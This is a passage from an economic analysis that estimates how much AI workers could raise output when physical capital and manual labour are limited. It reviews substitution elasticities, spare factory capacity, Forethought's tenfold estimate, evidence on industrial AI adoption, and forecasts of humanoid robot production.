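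The large gap between the two camps therefore comes almost entirely from the elasticity, and Epoch AI estimated its high value from pandemic data. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell only 9.2% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Some of that fall came from millions of people stopping work altogether. Epoch AI reasons that such a sudden shift should have reduced GDP far more if remote and in-person work were strong complements. Fitting the production function to the data gave an elasticity of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns readers not to take this figure literally.

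Most people who went home during the pandemic kept doing the same work. An accountant who moved from an office to a kitchen table did cognitive work in both places, while many drivers, nurses and warehouse workers carried on in person. The pandemic showed that much office work can be done outside the office. But the economy didn't suddenly have more cognitive work and less physical work, so its resilience is weak evidence on whether one can replace the other.

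Epoch AI also considers this reading and argues that it makes little difference, because if people could do more of their work remotely than expected, AI workers could take over more of it and the gain would again be large. The gain would be large either way, but its size would differ greatly. With an elasticity of 0.6, even unlimited cognitive work raises output tenfold only if physical input receives less than 22% of income. None of the measures of physical work discussed earlier is that low, even before adding the income of machines and buildings.

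An elasticity of 10 also gives an implausible result when physical input is set to zero. With Epoch AI's other values, a hundredfold increase in remote work would raise output about 31-fold. If every non-remote worker then stopped working, including all farmers, builders and nurses, output would fall by only 4%, to about 30 times today's level.

Epoch AI's second source is the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor. A review of 682 estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and suggested a true value near 4 after correcting for publication bias. This figure probably overstates how easily AI workers could replace physical work, because skilled people can do physical work themselves. If drivers become scarce, a graduate can learn to drive a truck, but an AI worker can't fill the job without a vehicle it can control.

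### Choosing an elasticity

The table sets the main proposals side by side. The right-hand column uses the value of t that best fits American income data.

| Elasticity | Basis | Ceiling if t = 1/2 | Ceiling if t = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Newer work by Jones, as reported by Bayesian Investor | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | Capital and labor, average across studies (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.35 | 1.19 |
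| 0.5 | Food and other goods (Epoch AI, low case) | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | Capital and labor in US manufacturing (Körding and Marinescu) | 2.83 | 1.84 |
| 10 | The shift to remote work in 2020 (Epoch AI, high case) | none | none |

All of these values come from other pairs of inputs. What happened to spending on computers and the absurd results of setting P to zero make a fairly good case for an elasticity below 1 when physical capital is fixed, but the case for any particular number is weak. For the next few years, 0.5 to 0.6 seems a reasonable central range, with 0.3 and 0.75 as alternatives to test. With t at two-thirds, the central range gives a ceiling of 1.5 to 1.84, and the alternatives give 1.19 and 3.38.

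A ceiling of 1.84 means that output could rise by at most 84% if AI workers did unlimited cognitive work, did all of it well and firms had fully reorganized around them. With ten times today's cognitive work, it could rise by at most 58%.

### Whether substitution gets easier with time

A firm that can't get enough steel this month can only plan its cutting more carefully, but over a few years it can redesign the product, and its customers can find alternatives. Similarly, when firms in Jones and Tonetti's model have time to change which tasks they automate, capital and labor become easier to substitute than the elasticity between tasks implies. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

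This supports using a lower elasticity for the first year or two and a higher one for a longer period. The higher elasticity should cover only what firms can change without new physical capital. If a warehouse installs robots, P rises and the ceiling rises with it, so an analyst who also raises the elasticity because "robots make substitution easier" counts the robots twice.

Bayesian Investor makes a stronger version of the objection. The post argues that once robots can do everything people now do by hand, human labor is no longer the weak link, so an elasticity that describes how human labor holds back growth stops mattering. It expects such robots around 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If the date is right, a ceiling based on human manual labor will be useful for only a few years. But the argument doesn't change the calculation for the years before the robots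 exist in large numbers, and the post expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain after 2030.

### Whether research can target the bottleneck

In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whichever tasks were holding them back. The formula supports this objection. With t at 0.5 and an elasticity of 0.6, physical input's share of income rises from 50% to 82% when cognitive work increases tenfold, and to 96% when it increases a hundredfold. Almost all the financial gain would then come from making physical work more productive, and firms could cheaply assign AI workers to that research.

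Successful directed research would increase P. A cutting pattern that gets 10% more parts from the same machine has the same effect as 10% more machines, and if every physical process improved that much, the ceiling would rise 10%. So directed research weakens the assumption that physical input is fixed, even if nobody builds new equipment.

It is hard to judge how much AI can raise output while physical capital is fixed. Körding and Marinescu cite a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity falls by 8% to 10% a year across the fields examined. The capacity to run AI workers is growing much faster, so a shortage of researchers shouldn't be the main problem. But many improvements to physical processes need tests on real equipment, which take machines out of production. Gains from reprogramming existing machines will come sooner than gains that require replacing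 them.

Coey also suggests treating AI workers as a third input, alongside capital and human labor, whose stock could grow quickly. That would relieve shortages in any task that AI workers can do. But no number of AI workers can do a task that needs hands, so the ceiling remains. Coey's more relevant suggestion here is that people and AI may do bottleneck tasks together, as when an AI worker guides an inexperienced electrician through a repair. This raises what each person can produce, and an analyst should count it as more P.

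### Industries without a physical limit

Tax advice, translation and software need very little physical input beyond chips and electricity. Using a single number for the whole economy seems to apply the same limit to them as to car plants. Whether that distorts the result depends on how buyers respond when these services become abundant.

Epoch AI contrasts farming with textiles. As farming became more productive and food got cheaper, people wanted other things and spent a smaller share of their income on food. Agriculture is now only 1% to 2% of American GDP. When British mills mechanized in the Industrial Revolution, the textile industry became a larger part of the economy because cheaper cloth attracted many more buyers, a lot of them abroad. A country can get around its own physical limits by exporting cognitive services and importing goods, but the world as a whole can't, because it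 has nobody to trade with.

Suppose that purely cognitive services make up 20% of the economy. Physical input must then account for 62.5% of income in the other 80% to keep its average share across the economy at 50%. Suppose also that the elasticity within those other industries is 0.6 and that cognitive work rises by the same factor everywhere.

If buyers also substitute between the two groups of products with an elasticity of 0.6, the result is the same as for a single aggregate. Output rises to 2.11 times its initial level with ten times the cognitive work, and the ceiling is 2.83 times. Cognitive services such as tax advice become almost unlimited, but people soon have as much of them as they want.

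If buyers instead keep spending 20% of their income on the cognitive services however cheap they become, the elasticity between the two groups is 1 and output no longer has a ceiling. Output is 2.41 with ten times the cognitive work, 4.27 with a hundred times and 6.95 with a thousand times. The gain is larger than before, but nearly all the difference comes after the first tenfold increase. A single aggregate is therefore a tolerable approximation for the whole economy over the next few years.

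A single ceiling for the whole economy is a poor estimate for any particular industry. A software company may have no physical ceiling worth calculating, while a trucking company with t at 0.8 and an elasticity of 0.3 has a ceiling of only 1.10. An analyst with industry data can run the formula separately for each group of industries and combine the results, using an elasticity that reflects how buyers shift their spending between them.

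## Estimating how much more existing plants and workers could produce

The ceiling calculation holds physical input fixed, but a country can get more physical work out of the machines it already has. Plants could run presses that now stand idle at night, and a machinist who loses an hour looking for a tool could spend it cutting metal. American plant managers' answers to a government survey imply that using this slack could raise output by roughly a third. Forethought's tenfold estimate is much higher because it also counts how AI could help the people running the machines and the firms that employ them.

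### Measuring spare capacity

Capacity utilization is actual output as a share of what the installed plant could produce on a stated work schedule. The Federal Reserve, which publishes the best-known American figure, defines capacity as the most a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule. A factory that can't sustain a night shift could therefore reach 100% utilization with its machines idle every night. American manufacturing ran at 75.8% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Capacity Utilization* (2026). China's factories ran at a similar 73.5%, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026).

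If American factories went from using 75.8% of their capacity to using 100%, manufacturing output would rise by 32%. Utilization that high has little precedent in recent decades. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) gives an average of 78.2% since 1972 and a high of 84.6% in the boom of 1994–95. Returning to that high would raise output by about 12%.

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys managers at a sample of about 7,500 plants. According to its *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, managers report the value of what they made, then estimate what they could have made at full production and in a national emergency.

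Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses this survey in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to set four benchmarks for how fully an economy uses its equipment. Binder uses them to calculate how fast an automated economy could grow, and the growth rates also give a rough estimate of how much more the same capital would produce. In the model, output per unit of capital rises in proportion to the growth rate plus depreciation. The last column assumes depreciation of about 7.5% a year, which fits Binder's figures.

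| Benchmark | Working pattern | Remaining downtime | Output from the same capital (current = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | As surveyed | All current downtime | 1 |
| Full production | Present shifts, with no idle machines | Nights and weekends without staff, normal maintenance | about 1.2 |
| Emergency | Staff around the clock, as in wartime | Maintenance, tool changes, cooling | about 1.35 |
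| 168 hours a week | Every hour of every week | None | about 2.1 |

These multiples apply to the mix of industries in Binder's fast-growing economy, which has far more machinery and construction than today's economy, so they are only a rough guide to what is possible today.

Binder describes full production as adding no hours to the present shifts, but managers filling in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Form MQ-C2* (2009) assume whatever shifts, hours and overtime they could sustain in the long run on a realistic schedule. A later version, the Bureau's *Form MQ-C2 Worksheet for Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization*, has much the same wording. Some managers have therefore probably included an extra shift already, and an analyst who adds another may count it twice.

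### Why machines stand idle

No plant can run 168 hours a week for long. Cutting tools wear out, equipment has to cool, and machines have to stop for repairs. Binder expects a fully robotic economy to operate between the emergency and 168-hour benchmarks, since robots could do maintenance faster than human crews. For existing plants with human workers, the emergency benchmark is the more sensible upper limit. Moving parts also wear roughly in proportion to use, so a machine that runs twice as many hours a week will need replacing sooner.

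Slack also varies between industries. Blast furnaces and many chemical plants already run day and night because stopping them is expensive. A furniture factory running one shift has far more unused hours, but it may lack the orders to fill them. In 2009, at the bottom of a recession, American manufacturing utilization fell to 63.4%, and better production planning would not have restored demand. The Census survey records managers' reasons for running below capacity, which an analyst should check before assuming AI workers could use the idle time.

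Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* examined how much urgent demand sped up production in past emergencies, such as mobilization in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. Epoch AI expects that robot output, too, can't rise much above its present trend until new factories open.

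### The tenfold estimate

Forethought's estimate starts with workers rather than machines. Manual workers would wear phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories, and would coordinate large projects by adjusting the plan as work progressed. Forethought thinks output could rise tenfold within a few years. It multiplies a factor of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs, then rounds the result from 12 down to 10.

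For the first factor, Forethought notes that American laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. This range is weak evidence about skill, because a laborer earning $26 in an expensive city may do no more work than one earning $13 in a poor county, and some of the higher pay may be for danger.

Studies of output within a single firm give better estimates, because they compare people who mostly share the same equipment and location. In one that Forethought cites, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Forethought uses three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.6 times the average in that study and 1.9 times in another. If performance follows a normal distribution, as Forethought assumes, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Raising the average worker by one standard deviation, to a level that about one worker in six already reaches,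 would multiply average output by 1.2 to 1.3.

AI can tell a mechanic which valve to check next, but it can't supply strength or a steady hand. On an assembly line with a fixed speed, a better worker makes fewer mistakes but doesn't produce more cars. However, David Manheim objected that real differences between workers have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so the best may be many times better than average. That seems plausible for repair and fault-finding, which depend mostly on knowledge, but much less so for lifting and carrying.

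### How much of the gap between firms AI could close

The factor of 3 for better-run firms comes from three papers on how much productivity varies between firms. In those papers, a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Forethought chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI without advanced robotics would improve things like equipment quality much less and more slowly.

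That allowance is a guess, and equipment isn't the only problem. Researchers often measure a firm's productivity by its revenue, so a firm with a strong brand or little competition can look more productive without making more goods. Some firms also benefit from their location, such as a quarry beside a growing city, and managers elsewhere can't copy that advantage.

Direct evidence on management gives a better idea of what firms can fix. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2013 field experiment by Bloom and colleagues in Indian factories. The results implied that improving management practices, such as setting targets and tracking problems, by one standard deviation raised a plant's total factor productivity by about 60%. American plants with practices that much better are about 23% more productive, or 52% after correcting for measurement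 error. The American figures come from comparisons between plants, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Better management could plausibly raise the output of existing US plants and workers to between 1.2 and 1.5 times its current level. Improving management by two standard deviations might raise it to as much as 2.3 times, but every plant in the country would then need practices that only about one in 44 has now.

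### More hands on the same machines

Forethought says that moving office workers into manual jobs could "easily" double output, but most of the new manual workers would have to share machines. If physical labor and capital receive equal shares of income, as in the ceiling calculation, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.6, doubling the number of manual workers raises physical output by 36%. If the elasticity is 0.3, output rises by 25%.

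The average covers large differences between kinds of work. Fruit picking, cleaning and house painting need little equipment, so twice as many people might do nearly twice as much. In a factory, the extra workers would mostly staff evening and night shifts. The emergency benchmark already assumes that plants run during those hours, so counting both the extra shifts and the extra workers who staff them would count the same output twice.

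| Factor | Forethought | More cautious range |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.2–1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.25–1.36 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded to 10 | 1.8–2.7 |

### Whether the gains multiply

Even the cautious total counts every gain in full, although some of them overlap. A well-run firm is productive partly because it trains people well and gives them clear instructions, which is also how AI is supposed to improve the workers. And if a paint booth sets the pace of a factory, neither faster welders nor a better schedule can raise output beyond what the booth can paint.

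Materials limit the whole economy more than they limit one firm. A factory that doubles its output can usually buy twice as much steel. But if every factory doubles its output, the steel mills have to double theirs, and many already run around the clock. Skilled direction can reduce waste, but it can't get much more iron out of a ton of ore.

Forethought itself is more cautious when it estimates how quickly factories could build more factories. It calls a sixfold gain from better workers and firms aggressive and uses two- to fourfold instead. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes a boom in which idle factories start up, more people move into manufacturing, and investors put large sums into robots, but total production still takes several years to double. Binder holds production methods fixed, so that forecast leaves out most of the gains Forethought counts.

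A doubling of physical output with existing equipment seems a generous estimate, and it would probably take years of reorganization and require many people to move into manual work. If they didn't move, the first two factors together would multiply output by 1.4 to 2, before any reduction for overlap between them. AI may find better methods than any firm now uses, which would justify a higher estimate, but nobody has measured such a gain across a whole industry.

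In the ceiling formula, extra shifts and extra manual workers raise physical input, P. Routine scheduling is already part of the additional cognitive input, I, so an analyst who raises I tenfold and then raises P for better schedules counts the same work twice.

### What happened when factories adopted AI

The best measurements of AI in factories predate the current generation of AI systems. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. In 2021, 22.8% of them used AI, for purposes including machine vision, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. This evidence shows what happens when a working plant has to change its routines, although none of these uses resembles an AI worker directing a whole factory.

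Productivity fell at first in plants that adopted AI. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues built an index of how much AI each plant used. Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had total factor productivity 1.33% lower than otherwise similar plants. A separate comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 found a productivity loss of about 2%.

Another method gave a loss of 44%. It compared plants by whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle, and assumed that this affects a plant's use of AI but not how well it otherwise runs. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having that expertise, about 3% of the sample. Managers with AI expertise may differ in other ways, although the method passed several checks. All three methods found a loss, so an early dip is fairly believable, but 44% shouldn't be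 used in a national estimate.

The plants' other records help explain the dip. Plants using more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old did worst, and they also dropped some of the management practices that had made them productive. Fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' loss. This is a problem for the tenfold estimate, which assumes that AI direction adds to good management, because in these plants AI partly displaced it.

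Learning can also reduce output. McElheran and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that searches for better machine settings by trying new ones on the production line. Some of the new settings will be worse than the old ones, so the plant makes less while the search continues.

The gains came later and were modest. Among younger plants, those one standard deviation higher on the index had about 2% higher labor productivity growth from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, more AI use was associated with 0.8% employment growth, while employment in the sector fell 1.5%. These comparisons include only businesses that survived, so they probably overstate AI's benefits somewhat.

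Today's AI workers can do far more than the software of 2021, and they may help plants adapt faster by finding faults and rewriting procedures. They will still need trial runs on real machines. For the first year or two, an analyst should include a case with no gain or a small loss, and phase in the larger gains.

### One plant and its limits

In an example with invented numbers, a plant machines cast-iron pump housings on two shifts, 80 hours a week. Its slowest machine, a machining center, can finish 10 housings an hour, while the washing and assembly stations can each handle 25. The machining center spends 30% of its staffed hours waiting for castings, tools or setup, so the plant makes 560 housings a week. Its foundry can supply 900 castings a week.

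An AI worker reorders the jobs and has tools ready before each one starts, which cuts the waiting to 10% and raises output to 720. The remaining 10% is tool changes and cleaning, so better scheduling can't raise output much further.

The machining center's speed is now the limit, so doubling the speed of the washing station would add nothing. A better cutting program lets the machining center finish 11 housings an hour, which raises output to 792. To make more, the plant has to run the machine longer. A third shift would bring the week to 120 hours, but it needs people to load castings and watch the cutting. The machining center could then finish 1,188 housings, but the foundry sends only 900 castings, so the plant could make at most 900 housings.

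| Change | Machining center could finish | Castings available | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 900 | 560 |
| Better scheduling | 720 | 900 | 720 |
| Faster cutting program | 792 | 900 | 792 |
| Third shift | 1,188 | 900 | 900 |

The AI worker raised output by 41% with the existing staff, and the third shift brought the gain to 61%. Multiplying the separate improvements gives 112%, which is too high because it ignores the foundry.

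The plant's starting utilization depends on what its manager considers sustainable. If the plant can sustain at most two shifts, full production is 720 and utilization is 78%, close to the national figure. If it can sustain three, full production at the old cutting speed is 1,080 and utilization is 52%. Managers filling out the Census form must assume that materials are fully available, so the 52% doesn't reflect any limit on the foundry's supply of castings. That assumption is reasonable for one plant, which might find another supplier, but the plants that use castings can't all find another supplier at once.

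If the foundry's furnace already runs day and night, the foundry would need another furnace to melt more iron. The AI worker could instead redesign the housing to use 10% less iron. The foundry could then pour 1,000 castings from the same amount of metal, and the plant has enough machine time to finish them all.

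## Counting robots and forecasting their production

A country with no spare capacity left in its plants needs more machines or more manual labor to raise physical output further. Robots could eventually supply both. Most robot statistics count machines without measuring how much work they do. A single total can include car-welding arms, vacuum cleaners and humanoids used for trade-fair demonstrations. To estimate physical labor from a count, an analyst has to work out how many of the robots are in service, which tasks they can do, and how fast and reliably they do them. Even on generous assumptions, all the humanoid robots that factories might build by the end of 2030 would do the work of only about 1% of the world's manual workers.

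### Robots in use and robots installed

Industrial robots have the best statistics. Factories had 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

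The stock of 5 million robots limits how much work robots can do now. Some of the 600,000 robots installed during the year only replaced old machines. The stock grew by about 410,000, so factories must have retired roughly 190,000 robots, or 4% of those they had at the start of the year. If they keep retiring 4% a year and annual installations rise steadily to 806,000, the stock will reach about 7 million by the end of 2029, 40% more than in 2025. Adding up the forecast installations without subtracting retirements would give an increase of 2.9 million robots instead of 2 million.

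### Why an arm is not a worker

A typical industrial robot is an arm fixed in one place. In a car plant, a welding arm repeats programmed movements on parts that a conveyor brings to it. If it makes as many welds in a day as six people, it replaces six welders at that station, but it can't unload a truck or look for a leak. If the plant stops making that car, the arm may sit idle until someone gives it new tools and a new program. Multiplying 5 million arms by six would give 30 million "workers", but nearly all of them could do only the jobs that robots already do.

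Existing robot arms already contribute to today's output, so the starting value of physical input, P, in the ceiling formula includes them. Only additional robots, or better use of the existing ones, can raise P. Increasing the robot stock by 9% raises P by much less than 9%, because robots are a small part of all machines and buildings. The simplest approach is to count new arms as capital, valued at their rental cost, and to convert only machines that can move between tasks into equivalent numbers of workers.

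AI workers could make robot arms more adaptable. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and better machine vision to lower the cost of installing robots and open up new uses. If an AI worker could rewrite an arm's program in minutes, a small workshop might use the same arm on ten different parts in a week. An analyst who has already included that gain as better use of existing plant would count it twice by adding it here.

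### Growth rates by type of robot

Epoch AI estimated how many robots of five types the world produced in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
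| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The total number of robots means little, because most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The figure for robot arms is slightly below the federation's count of installations, which came out five months later.

Epoch AI calculates that if the trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 593 million wheeled robots by 2031. These figures appear to be running totals. With a doubling time of 42 months, about 108 million wheeled robots would be produced in 2031, so treating the 593 million as annual output would overstate production more than fivefold.

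Epoch AI puts little trust in the trend in humanoid production. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. But makers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so they still have easy ways to expand.

Quadruped robots are a better guide to what happens once a new kind of robot becomes useful, because customers buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers have brought prices more than 90% below those of the American firm Boston Dynamics, and entry-level models now cost about $1,600. Robot arms show that growth can speed up again after slowing. Their production had leveled off before China's manufacturing boom set off new growth in the 2010s.

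### Why counts of humanoids disagree

The counts for 2025 are fairly close. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's figure. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), Omdia, another market research firm, estimated about 13,000 and attributed 32% of them, or about 4,200, to Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese makers. Unitree's stock market prospectus reports 5,511 shipped, so Omdia's total was probably at least 1,300 too low.

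Research firms' counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 differ. The lowest is Smart Analytics Global's 19,100, reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

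Two Chinese industry bodies published much higher figures. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted more than 30,000 humanoids from Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put Chinese shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

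| Count for the first half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | under 6,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | about 11,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers) | over 30,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
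| Committee of 100 (Chinese shipments) | over 40,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Nobody has published an explanation. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the Committee of 100 did not disclose how it counted. An earlier Chinese report, which gave about 14,400 for all of 2025, didn't disclose its method either. But company figures rule out some possible reasons.

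Counts may differ because some include robots that makers have built but not yet sold. In 2025, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to its prospectus. The highest number is only about 10% above the lowest, so for an established maker the choice of measure can't double the total.

The two largest makers can't account for the difference either. AgiBot had built 15,000 robots by late June 2026, according to Jungco's *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone* (2026). It shipped more than 5,100 in 2025, which leaves at most 9,900 for the first half of 2026. Unitree had built around 18,000 by August 12, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Subtracting the 5,511 it shipped in 2025 leaves at most 12,500. Together the two companies could have shipped no more than about 22,400,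 so a Chinese total of 40,000 would require at least 17,600 robots from other makers. That is about three times the number Counterpoint Research found and 1.5 times the number IDC found.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about smaller makers and about which machines count as humanoids. Unitree's total leaves out robots on wheels, but AgiBot's range includes half-size and wheeled models, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). A count that included every small two-armed machine on a wheeled base could plausibly reach 40,000. Robots that makers keep for trials or collecting training data could add more. Morgan Stanley leaves these out of its forecasts, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

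The range of 22,000 to 25,000 is a better starting point for estimating physical labor, because those counts list shipments by company and roughly match what the companies say they have built. The 40,000 figure is worth testing as a high case. Mixing the two is the worst option, because comparing 16,000 for 2025 with 40,000 for half of 2026 would suggest fivefold growth in a year, much of it due to the change of source.

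### Output of the largest makers

The latest count suggests that growth is slowing a little. The Russian news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) reports in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) that Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January. Each company's third-quarter figure below is the quarter's total multiplied by the company's share.

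| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,100 | 9,700 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,511 | 7,000 | 4,200 |
| UBTech | 1,079 | about 1,000 | 3,200 |
| World | about 16,000 | 22,000 | 16,000 |

Third-quarter shipments were 45% higher than the first-half average of 11,000 a quarter. The midpoints of the two periods are about four and a half months apart, so this growth implies a doubling time of about eight months, compared with Epoch AI's six. But one quarter is weak evidence, and more than half of the increase came from UBTech. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots than its quarterly average for the first half, which is consistent with its own production figures. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives AgiBot's total production as 20,000 by September, about 5,000 more than in late June.

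These companies make different machines. UBTech's full-size humanoids brought in about 820 million yuan in 2025, including services, or roughly 760,000 yuan (about $114,000) per robot sold. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan, or about 200,000 yuan per robot shipped. A rise in shipments could therefore come from cheap robots for performances or expensive ones for car plants, which would have very different effects on physical labor.

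Capacity figures need similar care, because they describe what a company could make if it had the orders and the parts. UBTech could build more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025, as 廖 reports, but it sold only 1,079 that year. Unitree plans a factory for 75,000 humanoids a year, more than the world will probably ship in 2026. American makers are far behind on actual output. Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

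### What buyers do with humanoids

Most humanoid robots don't yet do the work of factory or warehouse employees. In 2025, more than 85% went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026). In the first half of 2026, about 69% went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centers, down from 83.8% a year earlier, according to IDC data cited by Koetsier.

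Counterpoint Research similarly reports that entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to service and guidance, which includes work in shops, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. At those shares, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, compared with roughly 300,000 industrial robots in an average half-year.

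Smart Analytics Global's figures seem to contradict this, with more than 70% of shipments going to "industrial and commercial" uses. But Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics shares add up to only 37%. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" includes entertainment. AgiBot's X2 model, for example, is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for shows. These robots earn money for the rental companies but don't help manufacture goods such as gearboxes.

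Some of the 4,000 robots are also still on trial. UBTech's robots have sorted, carried and assembled parts on trial production lines, and several exhibitors at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August described similar trials with manufacturers. In the third quarter, Counterpoint saw the most progress in shops, theme parks and public transport. It had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027, which now looks much too high.

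### Market forecasts for 2030

Forecasts that assume no sudden leap in what robots can do mostly put shipments in 2030 between about 450,000 and 750,000.

| Forecaster | Humanoids shipped in 2030 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 | China, external sales only |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 | World |
| IDC | over 750,000 | World |

Counterpoint Research projects that the world will ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If it does, production would have to double about once a year to reach 750,000 in 2030, which is noticeably slower than the current pace.

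Forecasters have been revising these numbers quickly. IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 in April to more than 750,000 in September. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Forecasts for 2030 should have a wide range around them, since even this forecast for the current year rose by nearly 80%.

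### Epoch AI's forecast after a surge in demand

Epoch AI estimates how fast robot production could grow if robots became able to do most manual tasks. Demand for them would then be almost unlimited, and money would no longer limit production. The estimate starts from the wartime speedups mentioned earlier, which come from the cases below. A growth factor of 2 means production doubled every year.

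| Case | Annual growth factor before | Annual growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

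Epoch AI's range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the highest ratio, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Leaving out rubber makes sense, because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, since they are the only robots in the table. But Epoch AI also reports that makers of these drones grew from small workshops to producing more than 2 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of only 32% a year. The 32% figure may cover a much wider market.

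Forecasts of robot production based on the wartime cases could be too high or too low. Governments ordered car factories to build military vehicles, and they might not do the same for robots. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more to their buyers than tanks, so firms would have a stronger reason to expand production.

To apply the range, suppose the surge comes at the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes that by then humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months, or a factor of 2.5 a year. Shipments in late 2026 fit that starting point. Third-quarter output was running at about 64,000 a year, and it would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 even if the doubling time lengthened to ten months.

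Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 gives an annual growth factor of 3.5, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5. Three years at those rates would raise production from 200,000 a year to between 9 and 33 million. Epoch AI rounds this to 10 to 30 million.

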